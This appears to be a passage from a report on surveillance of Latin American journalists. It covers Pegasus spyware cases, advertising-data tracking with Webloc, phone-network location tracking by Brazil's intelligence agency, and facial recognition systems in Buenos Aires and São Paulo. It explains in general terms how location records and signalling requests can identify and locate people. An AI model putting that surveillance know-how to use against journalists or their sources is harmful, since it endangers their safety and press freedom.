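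Many of the journalists worked for *El Faro* and *Gato Encerrado*, two investigative outlets that President Nayib Bukele's government had harassed for years. *El Faro* counted 22 of its people among the victims. León also lists reporters from *La Prensa Gráfica*, *El Diario de Hoy*, *Diario El Mundo* and *Disruptiva*, along with independent journalists and staff of the human rights organisation Cristosal. Spying on so many newsrooms at once suggests that the operator was interested in the critical press as a whole, not just in a single leak.

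The victims were working on subjects sensitive for the government, above all an alleged pact between officials and a gang. *El Faro* published an investigation of talks between the government and the MS-13 gang in September 2020, two months into the period of infections. But a phone reinfected 40 times is under more or less constant surveillance, so matching individual infections to individual articles explains less here than in Mexico.

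The operator carried out several infections even after the Pegasus Project put NSO on front pages around the world in July 2021.

Circumstantial evidence makes the Salvadoran state by far the most likely operator of the spyware used against 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists over sixteen months. NSO says it sells only to governments, and it is hard to think of a foreign government with a comparable motive to read their messages. Bukele's office told Reuters that El Salvador was not a customer of NSO. No contract has surfaced to contradict this, and the investigators did not confirm who was responsible.

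### The Dominican Republic

Nuria Piera, one of the best-known investigative journalists in the Dominican Republic, has spent much of her career reporting on official corruption. Amnesty International reported in May 2023 that Pegasus had infected her phone three times in 2020 and 2021. It did not establish which Pegasus customer was behind the infections. Chapter 11 of *Chasing Shadows*, a book on the spyware trade, cites *The Guardian*'s story on the finding.

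A single confirmed case in a country could mean that the operator was unusually interested in one reporter, or that hardly anyone else there has had a phone examined.

### Panama

NSO sold Pegasus to Panama's government in 2012, under President Ricardo Martinelli, and its co-founder Shalev Hulio signed the contract. *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* (Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau, 2026) describes the investigation that prosecutors opened after Martinelli left office in 2014 into the alleged illegal interception of more than 150 people's communications. The alleged targets included journalists, political rivals, judges, businessmen and diplomats.

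The evidence in Panama comes from witnesses and official files, not from examining reporters' phones. Ismael Pitty, a former analyst at Panama's National Security Council, testified about whom Pegasus was used to watch. Newsroom Panama's *Martinelli got Pegasus in exchange for votes for Israel* summarises his list as political opponents, union leaders, businessmen and commercial competitors. These targets reflect broader and more private interests than in Mexico or El Salvador, and the press seems to have been one target among several.

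Martinelli has called the case politically motivated. In 2021 a court acquitted him after finding no evidence that he had ordered the interceptions, but two other former officials received 50-month sentences in 2023 for privacy offences related to Pegasus. Two more intelligence officials reportedly surrendered in March 2026 after 11 years on the run and still face trial for privacy offences.

According to Panamanian migration records reported in July 2026, Hulio entered Panama on 3 December 2013 with an Israeli diplomatic passport. The records give his profession as "diplomat" and the purpose of his visit as "recreation", and he told officials he would stay at the Israeli embassy. They spell his name "Shalev Holy", as he had when he signed the Pegasus contract, and the identity number matches the one in his Israeli company filings. Hulio says the allegations about the passport, and about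 any role representing Israel, are entirely false. NSO and two Israeli ministries did not respond to the reporters.

The records look reliable because the number and date of birth match and a former senior Panamanian official confirmed the passport's use. Their implications are less clear. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, thinks the separation between NSO and the Israeli government may be a smokescreen. The diplomatic passport suggests that the salesman had official help, which is consistent with the requirement that Israel's defence ministry approve every export of Pegasus. It does not show that Israel chose targets or saw what Panama collected.

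### Colombia

Colombia's case is a purchase without a known press victim. The reported $13 million cash payment remains the main evidence.

A newer accusation came from Andrés Idárraga, then justice minister. León reports that in early 2026 Idárraga said someone had hacked his phone with Pegasus, and blamed the defence ministry. This is only an accusation, and Idárraga is not a journalist. León still lists Colombia among the countries with documented cases, in an article whose headline begins with journalists. Colombia's presence on such lists does not mean that anyone has found Pegasus on a Colombian journalist's phone.

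Colombian journalists still have cause for concern. If the purchase took place as reported, an agency had a tool that could read their messages and left little record of paying for it. The public does not know who used the tool or for how long.

### Ecuador, Costa Rica and the warnings of 2026

On 13 August 2026 Apple warned two Ecuadorians that they might be targets of mercenary spyware. *Apple alerta a ecuatorianos por posibles ataques espía* (Espinoza, 2026) names them as Gabriela Panchana and Fernando Cornejo. Panchana is the closer of the two to being a journalist. IPS's *Ecuador* (2026) describes her as an activist and communicator who founded two digital platforms, En Voz Alta and Rumbo Plural, and faces legal proceedings over her online activism. Cornejo used to head Segura EP, Guayaquil's municipal security company.

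Local coverage connected the warnings with Pegasus, and Cornejo said the attack on him had features associated with it. An Apple notification cannot establish that Pegasus was used. Apple sends these messages to people whom attackers may have singled out "because of who they are or what they do", and does not say which government or group was responsible. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) notes that Apple alerted users in 110 countries that month, so two public cases in Ecuador are not evidence of a special campaign there. The warnings are still a good reason to have both phones examined.

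The Ecuadorian government was already under suspicion. In 2024 an inquiry began into whether President Daniel Noboa's administration had bought Pegasus to spy on opponents, journalists and activists. León mentions no outcome, and the purchase is so far unproven. Two people in Ecuador were probably targeted, but it is not known by whom.

Less is documented in Costa Rica. Spyware came up in August 2026, when an opposition legislator challenged a decree that makes all government security activity, including purchases, a state secret. A pro-government legislator, Kattia Calvo, replied that "the Pegasus operation" had nothing to do with it, which led people to ask what operation she meant. President Laura Fernández denied that any purchase was in progress. No evidence contradicts her, but under the decree the records that could confirm her denial would be secret, so the public would have no ordinary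 way to check it.

Apple sent another round of spyware warnings at the end of October to users in 99 countries. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) names a reporter based in Turkey and a Lebanese filmmaker as recipients. Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who verified several of the notices, had seen no signs of compromise in the logs.

Citizen Lab has published several new Pegasus findings in 2026, but its *Pegasus* page lists no newly confirmed infection in Latin America. According to CyberScoop, the first infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab confirmed was in Serbia. The latest confirmed infections of journalists described here therefore date from 2021. This does not show that governments have stopped, because spyware companies have become better at erasing traces since then, and some customers may have moved to products that investigators know less well.

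### NSO's answer

Since the first Mexican cases, NSO has said in much the same terms that it sells only to authorised governments, for use against crime and terrorism, and does not operate the systems itself. In PBS's *Global Spyware Scandal*, a documentary about the Pegasus Project, the company also promises to investigate "all credible claims of misuse".

NSO's lawyer Joseph Akrotirianakis told the judge in the WhatsApp case that the company does not know what its clients are investigating and "wouldn't want to know", The Record reports. There is a reasonable argument for this, since police forces don't normally share their case files with a software supplier, but it makes NSO's promise to investigate misuse less convincing. If NSO doesn't know whom its customers are watching, it has to rely on outside complaints and then ask for an explanation from the customer that may have abused the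 system.

If NSO does not know why anyone selected Raphael or the staff of *El Faro*, it also cannot defend the surveillance by saying they were legitimate criminal suspects. Only the customer could say that, and the governments of Mexico and El Salvador deny any spying, so neither has offered a reason.

### Which stories and which moments

Most of the reporters in these cases were investigating the state. In Mexico they covered presidential corruption, the 43 missing students and killings by soldiers or police, and in El Salvador the government's dealings with gangs. Some also covered crime, but often its links to government, as in Raphael's book on the Zetas. The main exception is the *Río Doce* journalists, whose paper covered drug trafficking. After a murder, someone tried to infect their phones using messages that blamed the killing on a cartel.

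This is broadly what one would expect from a product sold to governments, but the known cases are a skewed sample. Most known victims work for prominent outlets, often in capital cities, and have contacts at R3D, Access Now or Citizen Lab. A small-town radio reporter who annoys a governor is much less likely to have their phone examined for spyware.

The timing of an infection can be persuasive evidence that a journalist was targeted over a particular story, but it is easy to overrate. Investigative reporters are nearly always about to publish something an official would dislike, so researchers who start from the date of an infection will usually find a sensitive story nearby. The *Animal Político* infection, on the day of publication, is hard to attribute to chance, as is the first message to *Río Doce*, whose sender used the murder as bait. Raphael's infection in December 2020 came a day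 after a prominent outlet repeated his attack on the attorney general. That timing is suggestive, but he had already been a target for more than four years, and an operator might have returned to him anyway.

The dates are also some evidence of what the operators wanted. An infection on publication day comes too late to stop the story, but it could still let the operators see who had helped with it, how officials' names came up and what the reporter planned next.

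### What happened to sources and newsrooms

Spyware can expose a reporter's confidential conversations with a source even if the reporter's own phone is not infected. The army's summary of Ramos's conversations included what he had said to journalists, so those journalists were exposed through his phone, and a forensic test of their own phones would have found nothing. The attackers who wrote to Emilio Aristegui seem to have tried something similar, targeting a journalist through a relative. This is the most awkward part of the problem for editors, because no newsroom can secure the phones of everyone its staff talk to.

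Whoever intercepts a conversation can also leak it. Raphael told R3D that in 2022 somebody took fragments of a private exchange out of context and sent them to his contacts, apparently to discredit him. In 2016 a recording appeared online of a call between Santiago Aguirre, a human rights worker, and a parent of one of the missing students. Aguirre also received Pegasus links. Neither leak has a proven connection to the spyware, since an ordinary wiretap could have captured the call and any participant could have forwarded the chat.

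The published investigations do not trace the arrest or death of a particular source to an infected phone. Such a link would be very hard to prove, because the source might never know why the police came and the reporter might not learn of the infection until years later. Raphael's phone was first infected in 2016, but the infection did not become public until 2022, so anyone who confided in him in the meantime had no warning.

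Newsrooms have changed how they work, and some have moved. Salvadoran reporters learned to test their own phones. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had already asked the state to protect *El Faro*'s staff, and when the infections became public, Access Now and its allies called on the government to comply. In April 2023 *El Faro* moved its legal and administrative base to Costa Rica. Its reasons included the Pegasus attacks, tax accusations, physical surveillance and pressure on advertisers. The move can't be attributed to spyware alone, since a government can also drive a newspaper out through the tax office.

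Moving abroad protects a newspaper's financial accounts better than its journalists' phones. Some NSO customers can target people outside their own territory, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Emilio Aristegui received the messages while he was in the United States. The country *El Faro* moved to now treats security purchases as a state secret, so the newspaper's staff would have trouble finding out if the government there ever bought Pegasus.

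## Location tracking through advertising data and phone networks

An attacker can use advertising data or the phone network to track a phone without hacking it. Neither method leaves spyware on the device, so examining a journalist's phone will not reveal the tracking. The evidence has to come from contracts, leaks and criminal investigations.

### What apps and ad auctions record

Ad auctions share a user's details with dozens or hundreds of companies, including those that lose the bidding. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) says this happens a few hundred times a day for an average European. The developers of many apps also include other companies' tracking software to add features, study their users or earn money. Surveillance companies can take part in the auctions or buy the data from brokers.

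A typical record contains a device identifier, the time, a location, the app in use and some details about the phone. Data from ad auctions can also include age, gender, interests and purchases. Tracking software inside an app may be able to read whatever the app can read, including nearby Wi-Fi networks. Brokers get precise locations mostly from apps that need them to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps.

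These records carry the same advertising identifier when they come from the same phone, so a buyer can join a morning location from a weather app and a night location from a game into one history. The identifier contains no name, and the advertising industry long called it anonymous. The US Federal Trade Commission says such identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers.

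### How a device gets a name

A phone's movements can identify its owner even if nobody has linked the phone's identifier to a name. If a phone is usually at one address at night and another during working hours, its owner probably lives at the first and works at the second. Few people share both addresses with anyone else. Journalists are especially easy to identify this way because newsrooms publish their staff's names.

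A leaked sales document for Webloc, a tool for searching this kind of data, explains the method to police. It maps one device's locations by day and by night, and says an analyst can safely deduce the owner's home and workplace from them. It also suggests sending "ground forces" to places associated with a suspect. Wi-Fi network names can help too, since some include a surname or business name.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc in this way in 2023. They searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, and found an apartment where the phone identifiers ended up after each crime. The data also led them to the bar where the suspect worked and to his former girlfriend.

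### Searching a newsroom or a meeting place

A Webloc user can draw a boundary on a map and search for devices that were inside it during a certain period. One screenshot in the sales document shows the routes of 103 people within a few blocks in Tel Aviv. The same search around a newspaper's office would return the phones of reporters, visitors, delivery riders and possibly passersby. Phones that appeared every weekday would mostly belong to staff, while one that appeared once, for an hour, might belong to a source.

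Searching location data for two places at once is more dangerous for sources than searching one. Another screenshot shows 1,433 location records from areas in Italy and Romania, and two devices that had been in both. An official looking for the source of a leak could search for devices that had been in both a ministry and the café where a reporter holds meetings, and might get a very short list.

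According to a 2023 document, Webloc holds three years of past data, so someone could also run the search after the story came out. The tool can send an alert when a new device enters an area, and a 2022 version could look for connections between people based on the places they had visited. These are ordinary database searches and do not need AI.

### Webloc in El Salvador

The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies launched Webloc in 2020. Penlink, an American surveillance company, has sold it since the two companies merged in 2023, as an add-on to the social media monitoring platform Tangles. A 2021 sales document advertised data on 500 million devices worldwide, each tracked at least once a month. That is a small share of the world's phones, and coverage varied by region. Citizen Lab could not assess how complete or accurate the data are today.

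There is good evidence that El Salvador's National Civil Police bought Webloc. *El Faro* reported the purchase in 2023, and Citizen Lab later obtained leaked documents, including the sales document from the Mexican reseller EyeTech Solutions. The police paid $680,000 for Webloc, Tangles and Lynx, a tool for running fake online accounts. Citizen Lab dates the purchase to December 2020 in one passage and to 2021 in others. According to *El Faro*, the police used the tools from at least January 2021 until January 2022. Citizen Lab found no later contract but does not rule one out.

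For most of that year, someone was also infecting Salvadoran journalists' phones with Pegasus. The overlap is a reason to investigate whether the police searched for those journalists in Webloc, but no published evidence shows that they used it to track any journalist. To prove that, investigators would need search records or testimony from someone who used the system. Los Angeles police, by comparison, have disclosed that they queried their Cobwebs system 1,319 times in 2023.

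Cobwebs does not seem to have considered journalists off limits. A leaked training manual from 2020 used the profiles of a journalist and Black Lives Matter activists as examples of whom to monitor with Tangles.

The evidence from other Latin American countries is weaker. Several Mexican authorities have bought Tangles, and a media investigation suggests that one contract might have included Webloc. Colombia's public prosecutor's office has Tangles licences, but Citizen Lab reports no sign of a Webloc purchase there. A 2025 Penlink brochure offers Webloc in Portuguese as part of a "digital intelligence package for national security", which suggests that Penlink is interested in Brazilian or Portuguese buyers but does not show that anyone bought it.

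#### Penlink's reply

Before publishing its report, Citizen Lab (2026) asked Penlink where its data came from and whether it included age, gender and interests. Penlink replied that Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers. It said its suppliers obtain users' consent through software in apps and filter out sensitive locations. The company also said that customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and combat trafficking, and that the report described some "products that no longer exist".

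Citizen Lab could not verify Penlink's claim about what Webloc contains, and notes that the 2025 brochure still advertises "demographic insights". Even if Penlink is right, removing age and gender would do little to protect a journalist, since home and work locations are enough to identify most people. The argument about consent is also weak, because someone who shares their location with a weather app to get a forecast would hardly expect the police to search their movements three years later. Filtering could help if it covered newsrooms, but Penlink does not say which places count as sensitive.

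### How phone networks reveal a location

A mobile network keeps track of which mast, or group of masts, each switched-on phone is near. When a subscriber travels abroad, the home and foreign operators exchange messages, known as signalling, to find the phone and connect its calls. Much of this signalling still uses Signalling System 7, a set of rules designed when a few trusted companies ran the world's phone networks. The system does little to check who is asking for information.

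A surveillance company that gets access to the system can pose as another operator. It sends the target's phone number to the home network to find out which part of which network is serving the phone. It then requests the phone's current cell, the area one mast antenna covers, from that serving network and looks up the cell's position in a database. The owner sees nothing on the screen. The method works on basic phones with no apps and when GPS is off, though operators can block many of these requests.

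Tracking through phone networks starts from a phone number, while advertising data are more useful to someone who knows a place and wants to find out who was there.

### Brazil's intelligence agency and First Mile

The best-documented case of phone-network tracking in the region involves First Mile (also written FirstMile), the Cognyte tool that ABIN used. According to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, an agent entered a phone number and saw the phone's last known position, based on data from phone masts. In a statement carried by O Jacaré's *PF investiga uso indevido de GPS por servidores da Abin* (2023), the Federal Police called First Mile intrusive software and said it had repeatedly broken into Brazil's phone network. This is consistent with a signalling attack, but also with other kinds of intrusion.

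A Gazeta do Amapá, a regional newspaper, reports that ABIN paid R$5.7 million for First Mile in 2018, without a public tender, and stopped using it in May 2021 after an internal inquiry. The tool could track up to 10,000 phones in any 12-month period, keep a history of their movements and send live alerts.

#### How many searches

The same newspaper reports that ABIN used First Mile more than 30,000 times in two and a half years. The news site Brasil de Fato cites investigators' figure of 33,000 illegal accesses to the phone network. Both counts come from press accounts of the investigation, and the prosecutors' main 2026 filing gives no total.

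The widely reported claim that ABIN monitored 30,000 people probably comes from a count of searches. An agent following someone's movements is likely to look them up more than once, so the number of people was almost certainly lower. The police objected to the searches because they lacked court authorisation. A search for a suspected drug trafficker would be illegal on the same grounds, so the illegal searches were not necessarily all political.

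#### Were journalists located?

The Federal Police have said the group behind the spying targeted journalists. In a July 2024 statement quoted by Laboissière (2024), they said the group's methods included fake profiles and information it knew to be false. Congresso em Foco names four journalists who appear in a police report from that month: Vera Magalhães, Mônica Bergamo, Luiza Alves Bandeira and Pedro Cesar Batista. Bandeira had uncovered a disinformation network on Facebook that the group's political wing used. Batista had organised a protest against President Jair Bolsonaro. The group tried to link Bergamo to Adélio Bispo, the man who stabbed Bolsonaro in 2018.

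People targeted by the group were not necessarily located with First Mile. A Gazeta do Amapá says the tool was used to follow journalists but does not name any. Congresso em Foco's *Quem foi espionado pela Abin e quem se beneficiou segundo a PF* connects First Mile with two politicians, Rodrigo Maia and Joice Hasselmann. It says the agency used the tool to monitor Maia's conversations, but that wording is probably imprecise, because First Mile located phones.

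In February 2024 Fenaj (2024), Brazil's national journalists' federation, and two other press associations asked the Supreme Court which journalists ABIN had monitored. According to Brasil de Fato, they wanted the information to seek redress, and argued that the spying might have violated the constitutional right to protect sources. ABIN replied that it was at the authorities' disposal and that the events took place under "past administrations".

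Location data could harm a journalist even if nobody followed them in the street. According to the police's final report, quoted in Correio Braziliense (2025), one part of the group ran First Mile and other tools, and another used the information to produce disinformation on a large scale.

#### The criminal case in 2026

The police formally accused 36 people of offences including criminal organisation, illegal interception and obstructing the investigation. In June 2026, the Procuradoria-Geral da República (2026), the office of Brazil's prosecutor general, told the Supreme Court that prosecutors had already used the evidence against four of the main figures: Bolsonaro, former ABIN director Alexandre Ramagem, and Ramagem's subordinates Marcelo Bormevet and Giancarlo Rodrigues. All four had been convicted in the cases over Bolsonaro's attempted coup. The prosecutor general asked the court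 to send the remaining accusations, mostly about breaches of official duty, to a lower court.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes largely agreed on 20 July 2026. Crítica's *Moraes arquiva investigação contra Bolsonaro no caso Abin Paralela* (2026) explains that he closed the ABIN investigation against Bolsonaro because the former president's sentence of just over 27 years already took the illegal monitoring into account. He closed it for Ramagem, who had fled to the United States, for the same reason. He also dropped the accusations against four other former ABIN officials, including Luiz Fernando Corrêa, another former director, because he thought the police had offered only general conclusions about their part in obstructing the investigation.

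The accusations against Bolsonaro's son Carlos and others went to the federal courts responsible for Brasília. Souza (2026) notes in *Moraes envia ação contra Carlos Bolsonaro na Abin Paralela ao TRF-1* that those courts can order new inquiries. Revedilho (2026) writes in *Arquivamento Abin Paralela* that the evidence remains valid for other investigations.

The convictions make the Brazilian case much stronger than an allegation, but they concern an attempt to overthrow democracy. A Crítica describes monitoring of public authorities, and the prosecutor general's filing does not mention journalists. The remaining proceedings could still establish whether ABIN used First Mile to locate any of the four named reporters. Nothing published on the case shows that AI chose the targets or analysed their movements.

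### Criminal groups

A drug cartel used phone data and city cameras to locate people, according to the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The audit says that in 2018, while the FBI was investigating the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a hacker his cartel had hired watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official posted there.

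The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain a list of calls and the phone's location. He also used Mexico City's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he met. The cartel then intimidated potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them.

The audit does not mention journalists, name any victims, or explain how the hacker got into the phone records or the cameras. It relies partly on someone connected to the cartel, who told an FBI agent about the hacker. But the FBI took the account seriously, and the method would work just as well on a reporter leaving a newsroom. The people the reporter went to meet could be in the most danger, as with the FBI official.

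### Where tracking fails

Location data are often too old or too vague to find someone at a particular moment. According to the 2021 sales documents, Webloc updated its data every four to 24 hours, so it was better at showing where somebody lived than where they were at a given moment. When an app cannot get a precise location, brokers may estimate it from the phone's IP address, which usually identifies only a city. Phone-network tracking can be more current, but one mast may serve thousands of people in a city or many square kilometres of countryside.

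ABIN agents used First Mile to try to track Allan Lucena, a business partner of Bolsonaro's son Renan, but failed, Congresso em Foco reports. One of them complained that they missed having the agency's monitoring system. A federal police officer resorted to filming Lucena in person, and Lucena noticed and went to the police.

Even accurate location data can point to the wrong person, because someone else may be carrying the phone. Relatives share handsets, and a SIM card registered in one person's name may be in another's phone. A search by location can also return the wrong people. If a newsroom shares a building with a dentist, a patient could look like a source. A Texas sheriff said that a police analyst using Webloc had found six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a particular shop, but did not say whether any of them led to an arrest.

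Citizen Lab argues that errors hardly matter in targeted surveillance, since 90% of the data can be wrong as long as it includes the target's identifier. This is convincing for finding a home address, because repeated visits to the same place stand out from the errors. It is less convincing for proving that two people met on a particular afternoon, when a single wrong record could get an innocent official fired.

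Changing the advertising identifier also interrupts tracking, though often only briefly. If the new identifier appears at the same home every night and the same newsroom every day as the old one, an analyst can easily link the two. Deleting the identifier and denying apps access to location give better protection against tracking through advertising data, but neither affects tracking through the phone network. Leaving phones behind protects a meeting from both methods, but only if both the journalist and the source do it.

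## Facial recognition in streets and at protests

Facial recognition cameras can identify people even if they leave their phones at home. Police in Latin America use facial recognition mainly to find people with outstanding arrest warrants, and official figures give some idea of how often it leads them to the wrong person. There is much less evidence that anyone has used it against reporters.

### From a camera to an arrest

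Live facial recognition starts with ordinary video from a street camera. Software finds the faces in each frame, crops them and aligns them so the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A machine-learning program then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. The program was trained on a large set of photographs to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person and different numbers for pictures of different people. The claimants in the Buenos Aires court case *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022) explained that the training photographs need not include anyone the police are looking for.

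The system compares each new template with the stored templates of everyone on the police watchlist and gives every pair a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert. An operator then usually compares the two pictures and decides whether to send a patrol. The officers who stop the person check their identity and decide whether to let them go or take them to a police station.

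A similarity score shows how alike two face templates are on a scale chosen by the software's maker. A score of 92% does not mean there is a 92% chance that the system has found the right person. How often a match with that score is wrong depends on the software, the quality of the images and the size of the watchlist.

### What the threshold changes

With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people the police want, including some in bad light or with their faces half turned, but it also flags more innocent people.

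Even a good facial recognition system can be wrong in about half of its alerts when innocent people far outnumber wanted people in the crowd. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. If the system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent faces, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

| Illustrative case | Wanted people among 1,000,000 faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
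|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Higher threshold: detects 80%, wrongly flags one in 100,000 | 100 | 80 | about 10 | 89% |
| Starting threshold, more wanted people in the crowd | 1,000 | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the watchlist. The one-in-10,000 figure is the chance that an innocent passer-by matches anybody on the list. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as the same person. It has to be far lower than one in 10,000, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on the list. If the false match rate is *f* and the list has *N* people, each passer-by has roughly an *N* × *f* chance of causing a false alert, as long as the result is small. With 40,000 people on the list, one false alert per 10,000 passers-by requires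 a false match rate of one in 400 million. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts unless the police also raise the threshold.

False alerts affect some people more than others. Someone who looks like a fugitive may set off an alert every time they walk past a camera.

### A journalist on the watchlist

A journalist whom the police have put on the watchlist has a different problem, because a correct match harms them. More accurate software makes them easier to find, and an operator who compares the two photographs will confirm the match. The police can also use the cameras to track the journalist without stopping them, so the journalist may never find out.

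Searching for a single person also produces far fewer errors. With the same false match rate of one in 400 million and only one name on the list, a million passers-by would produce an average of 0.0025 false alerts, so almost every alert would correctly identify the journalist.

In a city full of cameras, journalists are likely to be recognised even if each camera often misses them. If each camera had only a 50% chance of recognising a journalist, someone who walked past five would have a 97% chance of being matched at least once. This assumes that the misses are independent, which they would not be if the journalist wore a mask.

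Police can easily find a picture of a television reporter. Identifying an unknown source from a camera image is harder because it requires a collection of named photographs, such as a national identity register.

### Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in April 2019. According to the newspaper El Cronista, the city's deputy head of government, Diego Santilli, defended it by saying that no human could remember the thousands of faces the courts were looking for, and that nobody would want 30,000 fugitives to stay free. The city stopped using the system in April 2020, during the pandemic. In 2022 Santilli's successor, Emmanuel Ferrario, claimed that it had led to the detention of more than 2,000 "murderers and rapists", El Cronista reports.

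The rules allowed the city to search only for people on the CONARC, a national list of people wanted by the courts. Searching for anyone else required a court order, as Argentina's public prosecution service, the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), explains. Two rights organisations, CELS and ODIA, challenged the system in court in 2020.

According to Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026), the case revealed that the city had made almost ten million requests to Renaper, the national identity registry, for biometric data such as face images. The wanted list had at most about 40,000 people on it. A technical examination also found that the facial recognition system included 15,459 people who were not on the list.

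Each of the ten million requests retrieved someone's data from the registry, which does not mean that cameras searched for that person, and the city may have made several requests about the same person. Tomás Griffa, a lawyer at CELS, told Canal Abierto (2023) that the city had accessed the data of several million people. The city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, replied that the requests were unrelated to facial recognition and that the system looked only for fugitives, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*.

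D'Alessandro's explanation could account for many of the registry requests, since a city government has other reasons to check identities. It does not account for the 15,459 people, because their data were in the facial recognition system itself. Some of them may once have been on the wanted list, which shrank from 46,000 entries to 33,000 in a 2020 clean-up. But the rules required the city to destroy a person's data once the court order against them ended, so keeping those people in the system would also have broken the rules.

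Amnesty International reports that the poor quality of the wanted list also led to several mistaken detentions. The official in charge of the list acknowledged that using it for facial recognition could produce false positives. Better face matching would not prevent such detentions, because the software can correctly recognise someone whose entry on the list is wrong.

On 7 September 2022 a judge ruled that the way Buenos Aires had implemented its facial recognition system was unconstitutional, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* explains. An appeals court upheld the decision in April 2023. The system was still suspended when Amnesty International published its report in August 2026.

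#### Were journalists among the people searched?

According to at least one news report, El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*, the city accessed the biometric data of millions of people nobody was looking for. The report attributes this finding to Roberto Gallardo, the judge who first suspended the system, and says those people included journalists, politicians, union leaders, judges and business people.

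This finding carries less weight than the later judgment. La Nación (2022) reports that in July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and granted the city's appeal against his suspension order. Amnesty International's summary of the later findings does not mention journalists.

The city accessed so many people's data that it very likely accessed some journalists' data too, but that does not show that anyone singled them out for their work. No published evidence shows that a journalist was among the 15,459 people loaded into the system or that a camera located one.

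### São Paulo

São Paulo's Smart Sampa is the largest facial recognition system in Latin America, according to AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026). It had 40,000 cameras by September 2025, half of them owned by businesses, apartment buildings and other private owners. The city has also put cameras on 100 police and municipal guard motorcycles and has started connecting buses to the system.

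The city publishes unusually detailed results. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the six months to 22 November 2025, when alerts led to 1,334 stops:

| Result of the stop | People |
|---|---|
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot after proving their identity | 7 |
| Taken to a police station and released: warrant no longer valid | 88 |
| Taken to a police station and released: face mismatch | 36 |
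| Taken to a police station and released: errors in the records | 5 |

About one stop in ten was a mistake, and most of the mistakes came from outdated warrants. Half of the 88 people with outdated warrants had been wanted over unpaid child support. Face mismatches accounted for 2.7% of all stops, or 3.2% if the seven people released on the spot were also mismatches, which seems likely.

According to São Paulo's figures, when people detained through facial recognition were released, the software had usually recognised the right person but the warrant was out of date. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly claims that more than 8% of those detained were released because of identification errors.

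The 36 misidentified people had to wait while officers established who they were, in some cases by checking fingerprints. A wait like that could make a reporter miss a protest. The city says nobody was arrested because of a face mismatch, but this is true only if being taken to a police station does not count as an arrest.

The figures can't show how accurate the software is on its own. Operators check every alert before sending officers, and the city counts only the stops that follow, which leaves out the alerts that operators rejected. It also gives no figure for how many wanted people passed the cameras unrecognised.

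After its first six-month review, the city raised the minimum similarity score from 90% to 92% to reduce false matches. Over the same period, the watchlist grew from about 80,000 faces to 172,000. All else being equal, the larger list would produce more than twice as many false alerts, which may have cancelled out some or all of the benefit of the higher minimum score. The city names the larger list as one reason for the mismatches.

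The figures also do not show whether the system makes more mistakes with Black people, a common concern about facial recognition in Brazil. The city has no race data for 27 of the 36 people stopped because of a mismatch.

#### The case for Smart Sampa

São Paulo has a strong case that the system finds fugitives. AFP reports that by March 2026 it had led to the capture of 3,000 fugitives, and that police had caught nearly 4,000 more people in the act of committing a crime. The second figure is weaker evidence for facial recognition, since an operator watching a camera can spot a robbery without identifying the robber.

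Murder and rape account for fewer than one in ten of the 1,198 arrests of fugitives, while robbery, drug trafficking and theft account for about a quarter. Half fall into a mixed category that includes unpaid child support and traffic and firearms offences. Ferrario's claim about 2,000 murderers and rapists in Buenos Aires therefore looks doubtful, although the two cities' lists may differ.

Smart Sampa also located 63 missing people in the same six months. Police returned 23 to their families and took the other 40 to police stations to close their cases. The city says police do this when a missing person is well and does not want to go home. Finding missing people is a good use of the technology, but it also shows that the cameras can find people who are suspected of nothing and may not want to be found, possibly including a source in hiding.

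The published results do not mention any use against journalists, but they show that the system is used for more than the watchlist. São Paulo's civil police, who investigate crimes, sent 407 requests for help during the six months, and the city supports such investigations with facial recognition and number-plate reading. The city does not publish a list of the people involved in those searches.

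### Rio de Janeiro

Rio de Janeiro has far less public information about errors. Brasil de Fato reports that police wrongly stopped a man named Natan in 2024 after a facial recognition error. He later went to a police station with legal help to clear up the problem. In the weeks before, the battalion involved had posted on social media about three successful uses of the technology.

Outsiders cannot work out an error rate if police announce their successes but not their mistakes. São Paulo's 36 mismatches may look worse than Rio's single well-known case only because São Paulo counts its mismatches.

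### Identifying people from protest footage

Police can also run facial recognition on recordings after an event. They can take an unknown face from a video and search for it in a collection of named photographs, without preparing a watchlist in advance.

In June 2025 Argentina's national security ministry told Amnesty International that specialists in the Federal Police run facial recognition searches only with a judge's authorisation and as part of active investigations, and that no system permanently scans the streets. The ministry said that an expert examines the software's result, which it described as only one indicator.

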